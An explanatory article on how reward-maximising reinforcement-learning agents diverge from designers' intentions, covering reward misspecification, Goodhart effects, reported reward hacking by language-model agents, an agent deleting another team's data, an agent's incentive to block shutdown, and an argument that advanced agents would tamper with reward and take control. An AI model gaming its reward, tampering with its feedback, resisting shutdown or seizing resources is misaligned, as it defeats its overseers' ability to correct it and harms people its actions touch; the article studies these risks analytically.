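# How Superintelligent Reward-Maximising Agents Can Diverge from Their Designers' Intentions

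## What a reward-maximising agent is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, where higher is better. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to discover which actions bring the most reward over time. The more common kind of machine learning instead fits a system to examples that people have already labelled.

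Programs for chess and Go learned to beat the best human players through reinforcement learning, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers of most state-of-the-art AI systems use it somewhere in training. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" (quoted in Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). A weak agent with a badly chosen score mostly fails in ways its designers can see and fix. The arguments about superintelligent agents concern agents much better than their designers at finding ways to raise the score.

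### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model of this set-up is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the ways the environment can be), a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a small grid of rocks and diamonds:

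| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | rock | | goal area | goal area |
| 2 | agent | | rock | | |
| 3 | | diamond | | | rock |
| 4 | | | | | |

The agent walks from cell to cell and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \text{diamonds in goal area} - \text{rocks in goal area}.$$

A state here is the position of the agent and of every object, and an action is a move in one of four directions. The agent can score in seven moves. It steps down to A3, walks right twice, pushing the diamond to D3, goes down and right to get underneath it, and walks up twice. The reward is 0 until the seventh move, and then 1 at every step for as long as the diamond stays put and no rock joins it.

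An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. It could also push a diamond against the left edge, which can't be undone because there is no cell from which to push it right. Reinforcement learning therefore scores behaviour by its return, the sum of rewards over time. In an episode of twenty time steps, the seven-move route earns a return of 13 and a twelve-move route earns 8.

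Where an episode has no fixed end, the sum can grow without limit, so theorists usually count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 in total if $\gamma = 0.9$, and 100 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The choice of $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. Aslanides (2016) measures this in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on idealised agents, by the effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small share of the available return remains. If that share is 5 per cent, the horizon is 29 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. Arguments in which an agent behaves well for a long time to gain something later depend on a long horizon.

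What the agent actually chooses is a policy, written $\pi$: the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Chance may enter into the environment, the policy or both, so the agent can only maximise the return it expects on average. The best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_t \mid \pi \,\right],$$

that is, whichever policy has the highest expected return. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, recall two classical results about it: every MDP has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, and a method called dynamic programming can find it. In a grid of twenty cells a computer does this easily. In anything like the real world it cannot, and practical agents settle for policies that do well without being the best.

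The same vocabulary applies to today's language-model agents. Such an agent does not see the full state, so its policy chooses actions based on past observations and actions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the policy as the model's internal parameters and the actions as mainly the text it produces.

Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions behind an MDP: time passes in steps, the agent can freely choose its actions, the next state depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property), and the rules of the environment do not change. They consider these assumptions acceptable because the modeller can make the state as detailed as the task requires. The state might be the position of the dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the state of the whole physical universe for an agent acting in the wider world. In the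 second case, the state includes the computer that calculates the agent's reward, so the agent can act on that computer too.

They also question the assumption that a designer can assign rewards to states so that maximising reward amounts to doing the task. The general form of this assumption is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can express any goal. Abel and colleagues report that an ordinary reward function can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences obey five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so it excludes the preferences of anyone who thinks some amounts of happiness and justice cannot be compared. Another rules out certain attitudes to risk. Some goals therefore have no exact reward function, even if the designer makes no mistakes.

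### Intended, proxy and observed reward

The diamond grid looks harmless because its designers could write down exactly what they wanted. The same is true of chess, where Van Roy notes that a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else covers a player's preferences, since the player cares about keeping the queen only as a way of winning. Few jobs outside games can be specified so exactly, and once the formula can differ from what the designers want, the term "the reward" becomes ambiguous.

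The *intended reward* is the reward that would express what the designers want, though often nobody can state it. The *proxy reward* is the function that designers use instead. They may write it by hand or learn it from data, for instance by training a network to predict how a person would rate a piece of behaviour. The *observed reward* is the number that reaches the agent. It comes from a physical process in which sensors collect information, a program turns the information into a number, and a computer stores the number.

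Suppose that the designers of the grid had carelessly counted every object in the goal area instead of subtracting the rocks, and that the agent also had some way to overwrite the stored result:

| Situation | Intended | Proxy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond in the goal area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two rocks | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal area empty, stored number overwritten with 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

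The gap between the first two columns of numbers is *reward misspecification*. An agent that fills the goal area with rocks is *reward hacking*, because it gets a high proxy reward but a low intended reward. In the bottom row, the agent has changed the process that produces the reward, which is *reward tampering*, or wireheading. Some authors use "reward hacking" for both, but Everitt and colleagues separate them because the fixes are different. Subtracting the rocks would fix the middle rows of the table but not the last.

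They write the intended reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ and the observed reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward function. The parameters in use, $\Theta_t$, can change over time, either because a user corrects them or because the agent interferes with them, as it can in a modified version of the grid.

### Superintelligence and AIXI

In these arguments, "superintelligent" means better than people at prediction and planning across many domains, so a chess engine does not qualify, however well it plays. Everitt and colleagues similarly describe growing capability as making better plans and better predictions of what would happen if the agent acted differently, including in complex environments that are new to it. This definition doesn't specify the agent's goals, and a more capable reward-maximiser gets more of whatever its reward function rewards.

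Theorists often reason about the extreme case, an agent called AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it by joining a general method of prediction, due to Ray Solomonoff, to the maximisation of expected reward. AIXI considers every computer program that might be its environment and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far. It gives each survivor $q$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so that a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. Then it picks the action that begins the best plan:

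$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{p} \; \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \, V^{pq},$$

where $p$ runs over the policies that fit the history so far and take action $a$ next, and $V^{pq}$ is the total future reward of policy $p$ in environment $q$. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. No computer can run it, since the sum is uncomputable. Its use is in thought experiments: if AIXI with a certain reward would do something terrible, then a lack of intelligence was not the problem, and adding more will not help.

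AIXI is a less perfect ideal than it first seemed. Aslanides reviews its known defects, including a proven tendency to stop exploring too soon in some cases and keep a suboptimal policy forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, and therefore never tries one. Hutter gives an example in which no agent can be sure of doing well. The first action leads irrevocably either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", with a reward of 0, and nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where. The most important limitation here is probably that AIXI is defined as separate from its environment and exchanging messages with it, whereas a real agent runs on hardware inside its environment.

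### Planning for reward and being shaped by it

AIXI chooses each action by comparing possible futures according to how much reward they contain. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily do this. During training, an algorithm scores the network's actions and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely in similar situations. The algorithm uses reward to make these adjustments, and the network can run for years afterwards without receiving any.

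Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later learn that the button delivers reward, but it would not necessarily try to press it, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at reward. Turner accepts that if the robot had already been choosing its actions to get reward, training would have reinforced that habit.

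Training selects for agents that get high reward, but those agents need not want reward, because any trait that goes along with reward in training is also selected for. Turner gives the example of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Bengio and colleagues describe a standard example, a video-game agent that received reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The reward function was correct, but the agent pursued neither the reward nor the coin.

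Trained networks could still aim at reward. Bengio and colleagues think that a sufficiently intelligent one would come to do so, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, studies models that may already do so. The paper defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and targets the grader's judgments instead of the behaviour the designers wanted. In training, a reward-seeker can produce the same outputs as a model that aims at the intended behaviour. As Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), the claim that a given kind of training yields a reward-seeker is a substantive hypothesis that the structure of the training does not settle.

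A theorem about AIXI, or about the best policy $\pi^*$ of some MDP, therefore does not apply to a trained network without the extra premise that training brought the network close to $\pi^*$, including in situations that training never contained. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the best policy, but Turner objects that the conditions of these proofs fail for real agents. Such a proof may require the agent to try every available action at least once, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

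### Where behaviour and intention come apart

The simplest way an agent can depart from its designers' intentions is through a wrong reward. If the proxy counts rocks as good, a better planner delivers more rocks without malfunctioning. Even with a correct proxy, an agent that can reach the sensors, the program or the people who give feedback may get more observed reward by changing them than it ever could by doing the intended task.

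Some designers would rather have the agent work out what people want by watching them than write a reward themselves. The agent then needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their actions. A bad model leads the agent to the wrong goal. For example, if an operator accidentally knocks a rock into the goal area, an agent that assumes people never make mistakes will conclude that the operator likes rocks there.

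Designers could tolerate all of these errors if they could always stop the agent and fix it, but stopping the agent reduces its reward. In the twenty-step episode, an agent that places its diamond with its seventh move and then runs undisturbed earns 13, while one whose operator switches it off after step ten earns 3. If some available action would keep the operator away from the switch and lose the agent less than ten points of return, the policy with the highest return includes that action.

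## When the reward leaves out part of what is wanted

A proxy reward can match the intended reward in every situation its designers have tried and still diverge from it when an agent is better at raising the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of YouTube, where too much emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction. Watch time was a reasonable proxy because people tend to watch longer when they enjoy a video. A weak recommender would mostly find videos that people enjoy, but a stronger one also finds videos that people keep watching without enjoying them.

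### Taking from what the reward leaves out

Leaving something people value out of a reward does harm when the agent can use it up to get more of what the reward measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them all there can be at once. The proxy reward includes only some of them.

In the smallest case, an agent splits a budget of 1 between two attributes, $a$ and $b$. The intended reward is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra bit of either attribute is worth less than the last, but the proxy is just $\sqrt{a}$. The agent starts at $a = 0.2$ and shifts the budget towards $a$. The last column of the table uses logarithms instead of square roots in the intended reward.

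| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy $\sqrt{a}$ | Intended $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ | Intended, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.447 | 1.342 | −1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1.414 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.894 | 1.342 | −1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.095 | −4.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | falls without limit |

The proxy works up to $a = 0.5$, and designers who tested only that range would see both rewards rise together. Beyond that point, each increase in $a$ adds less to the intended reward than the matching decrease in $b$ takes away, and by $a = 0.8$ the intended reward has fallen back to its starting value. At $a = 1$ it is well below that value, although the proxy has risen the whole way. With square roots, the loss is limited to what $b$ contributed, but with logarithms it has no bound, because $\ln b$ falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

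Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the intended reward below any given level, whatever algorithm the agent uses, if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is closed and bounded.) This typically holds because returns diminish and costs rise. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

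The model also assumes that increasing any attribute always uses up some of the shared limit. This excludes cases where an attribute left out of the reward helps produce one that is included. For example, an agent rewarded only for this decade's harvests has a reason to look after the soil, at least until the last few harvests. The argument applies to things people value that are of no use to the agent, or that the agent can replace with something that takes fewer resources.

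### Why almost no proxy is safe by construction

Perhaps designers could choose what to leave out so carefully that raising the proxy never does harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this idea precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

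$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy that raises the proxy return can lower the intended return. Unhackable pairs are of little interest if the two rewards are equivalent and so rank all policies identically, or if either reward is trivial and so gives every policy the same return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the intended reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts.

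This proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the intended reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the intended reward. The pair of rewards is hackable because the first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the intended reward.

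Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the number of times $\pi$ can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. A reward function is then an even slope over the space of points, with a single uphill direction. If two slopes have different uphill directions, some direction leads up one and down the other. A policy that mixes its actions has room around it, so a small step in that direction gives a second policy, and the two rewards rank the pair in opposite orders. No such step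 exists if the uphill directions coincide, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one slope is flat, which makes it trivial.

The theorem still holds when the set is limited to policies that come close to the best proxy return, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. It fails for finite sets, because the step may lead to a point where there is no policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for finite sets, every reward function can be paired with an unhackable one that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents with a correct reward but an imperfect model of the world. On large sets of policies, an agent that plans with such a model can almost always find a change that looks like an improvement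 in the model but makes things worse in reality.

The definition is very strict, so a pair can count as hackable even when maximising the proxy does little harm. A robot that maximised the attic-and-bedroom proxy would still clean two rooms out of three every day, yet the pair is hackable. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but a policy that did so would make its reward hackable too. They stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does rule out a guarantee of safety based on the reward function alone. Designers also need to know which policies the agent could find, and a more capable agent can find more of them.

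### Early experiments with stronger optimisers

Pan and colleagues tested what happens as agents get better at optimising a faulty proxy reward. They used four simulations (highway traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine proxies that weighted something wrongly, measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too few places. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some threshold, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

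In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes and rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks parked their cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars already on the highway kept moving, but the average commute time also went up because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

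Pan and colleagues also found that hacking can occur even when the proxy is not plainly bad. The proxy and intended reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, including some where hacking occurred, so a high correlation in testing is weak evidence of safety. However, four of the nine faulty proxies did no measurable harm. In Riverraid, for instance, better pilots did well on both rewards.

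*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same effect in language models. Developers often train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score serves as the proxy reward. Since human comparisons are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. Its "gold" score represented the intended reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

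They optimised against the proxies in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and set $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

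$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, with the first peaking at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

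They distinguish two causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores, the first of which is noise. If the proxy equals the intended reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is real, so more optimisation never makes things worse. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the fall after the peak, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

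*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. More reassuringly, Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and did not over-optimise more. But they compared only those two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy on purpose.

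### When a penalty for change fails

RLHF usually includes a safeguard against over-optimisation. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. The hope is that a policy close to $\pi_0$ stays where the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked only like stopping early: at any given distance from the start, the gold score was no better with it than without it.

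Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail altogether. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the intended reward and $X$ is an error, and ask how often $X$ is extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under $\pi_0$ an error above $t$ has probability $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. A new policy could produce errors above 1,000 once in every hundred answers and otherwise behave as before. That raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from $\pi_0$ of about 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in every 100,000 answers also raises the average by at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003. With even larger and rarer errors, the average proxy reward can be made arbitrarily high while the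 divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all the policy's answers are still ordinary, and the intended reward is no higher than at the start. If errors above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$ instead, which is a light tail, both versions have a divergence of about 10, so making the errors larger and rarer no longer reduces it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed intended reward, loosening the penalty makes the intended reward grow without limit. They found mostly light tails in two open reward models. They also searched for sequences of text with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring result 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

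So the catastrophic case is possible, but these reward models do not seem to exhibit it. Even when a catastrophic policy exists, training may settle on another one. But light tails are not enough for safety, since Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on quality, so the answers the reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the cap can also misspecify the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

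### Language models in the gridworlds

In 2017 researchers published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles in which the agent's observed reward can differ from a hidden score for what the designers actually want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts contained the grid and the available actions, but no description of the goal, the reward or the safety rules. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are the average scores of two of the models on three of the puzzles:

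| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove round the track.

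It is debatable whether all of this is reward hacking, since a model may miss a goal it does not know. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so ignorance of the goal explained a good part of the failure. It still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no such instruction. High scores can also be misleading. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

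Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence, because in them the observed reward shaped the behaviour. They trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on four of the puzzles. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed and the hidden reward, with no such gap between the two. After training in Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0 by moving back and forth over one arrow. The Qwen model that drove proper laps had earned an observed reward of 24, so the two strategies were rewarded almost equally, and the models learned the easier one first. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. However, Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the largest runs on these two puzzles before they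 fully converged.

They tried several remedies, none of which removed the problem: crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the agent to explore, giving it a longer memory of past moves, and adding a bonus for varied output. These remedies change how the agent learns but not the reward, so their failure is not evidence against fixing the reward itself.

### How often frontier models hack their rewards

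METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has counted cases of reward hacking on realistic software and research tasks. In its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 hacked its reward in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked its reward in every run. A likely reason is that RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, though METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder.

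A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 hacked the reward in all 10 runs of one task. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction that gave the model more context about its situation cut the count to 3 out of 10. Such a large effect from wording suggests that these rates depend on the test as well as the model.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model uses bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle depended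 heavily on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

The newest figures come from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The task counted free space but left out the other team's work, which makes it a small-scale case of the budget argument.

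The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra used different tasks and definitions, so their figures do not measure a decline. But rates on a single test ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, so capable models do not inevitably hack at a high rate. None of these tests can count hacks that its detector missed. A low rate also does not show how training on hackable tasks affects a model's motives.

### Patching the reward

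Most of the faults described so far have an obvious fix. The traffic designers can reward short commutes, and the boat's designers can reward completed laps. An optimist would therefore say that designers should watch the agent and fix each fault as it appears. Developers work roughly this way today. Skalse and colleagues conceded in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

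Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method can work in their model. Designers who periodically update the proxy to reward whatever currently matters most can secure steady improvement, even though every proxy is incomplete. In the budget example, they should reward $a$ at first, since at $a = 0.2$ a little more $a$ is worth twice as much as a little more $b$. If they check each time the agent has moved a tenth of the budget, they can stop it at $a = 0.5$, where the intended reward is 1.414. If the agent moves the whole budget to $a$ between two checks, the intended reward falls to 1.000.

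The proof therefore requires that the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, that people know what matters most at each moment, and that the agent does not waste resources. The first requirement gets harder to meet as agents improve. The thresholds in Pan and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution, because the behaviour of the smaller networks gave little sign of what the larger ones would do. Pan and colleagues also built automatic detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

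*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that misspecification is fundamental and not just the result of poor engineering. It compares a reward function to an employment contract, which also never covers every situation. Human workers fill the gaps because they consider what their community regards as wrong, which an agent that only maximises its reward does not do. On this view, designers can patch individual gaps but never all of them, and the agent may find gaps that nobody else can.

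Stopping training early helps when the intended reward rises before it falls, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues, and when designers can bound how wrong the proxy might be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule from such a bound. The designers consider every reward function within a chosen angle of the proxy and stop before further training would reduce the reward under any of them. This provably avoids the fall if the intended reward is in that set. But the reward under most of these functions would have kept rising, so a cautious designer will often give up real gains.

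Better proxies help too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and so did more data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. According to their formula, collecting fresh comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model $k$ times should add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. If that held exactly, the peak would be $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far from the start. They expect it to hold only up to some number of rounds, and it assumes that the people making the comparisons can still tell good answers from bad ones. Every method that relies on repeated correction also requires that the agent let its designers change the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list as a condition of their result.

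## Why an advanced agent would take control of its reward

Better proxies and prompt corrections improve the formula behind the reward, but they do not stop an agent from overwriting the result, as it could in the diamond grid. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if the formula were perfect. Their argument rests on six assumptions and ends with the agent competing with people for the resources people need to survive.

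### The box and the camera

To set misspecification aside, the argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly measuring how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts with no description of how the world works, so it has to learn from experience how its actions change the number.

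Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence telling an agent to make the world better into a program that picks actions accordingly, though he does not call it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions quite well, but they learned to do so partly from rewards, which also passed through programs and computer memory.

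Once the agent has collected some rewards, it looks for a rule that explains them. In the *distal model*, the reward equals the number the box displays, while in the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera records. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it.

Ordinary experience cannot separate these models. By Bayes' rule, data $D$ change the odds between them as follows:

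$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid D)}{P(\text{distal} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{proximal})}{P(D \mid \text{distal})}.$$

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same rewards, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds remain unchanged even after a million ordinary rewards. To tell the models apart, the agent needs a case in which the number on the box differs from the number in the camera's view. In The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter give a simple example in which the agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the box.

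| Situation | Box | Camera | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper marked "1" in between | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The test refutes the distal model because the designers wired the reward to follow the camera. No test could show that the reward follows the box when the camera sees something else. The agent might discover that the reward depends on something even nearer to it, such as the signal in the wire behind the camera, but that signal is even further from the box. More generally, Cohen and colleagues write that an agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent."

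The same question arises without the magic box. If designers sent the agent economic statistics over the internet, it could consider whether its reward depends on the economy or on the incoming data. A chatbot that learns from users' praise could consider whether its goal is to satisfy them or to receive the words of praise.

### Six assumptions

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through the assumptions in order:

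1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so takes into account what it could gain by learning more.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias for the distal model over the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models at little cost.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably take over the world.
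6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

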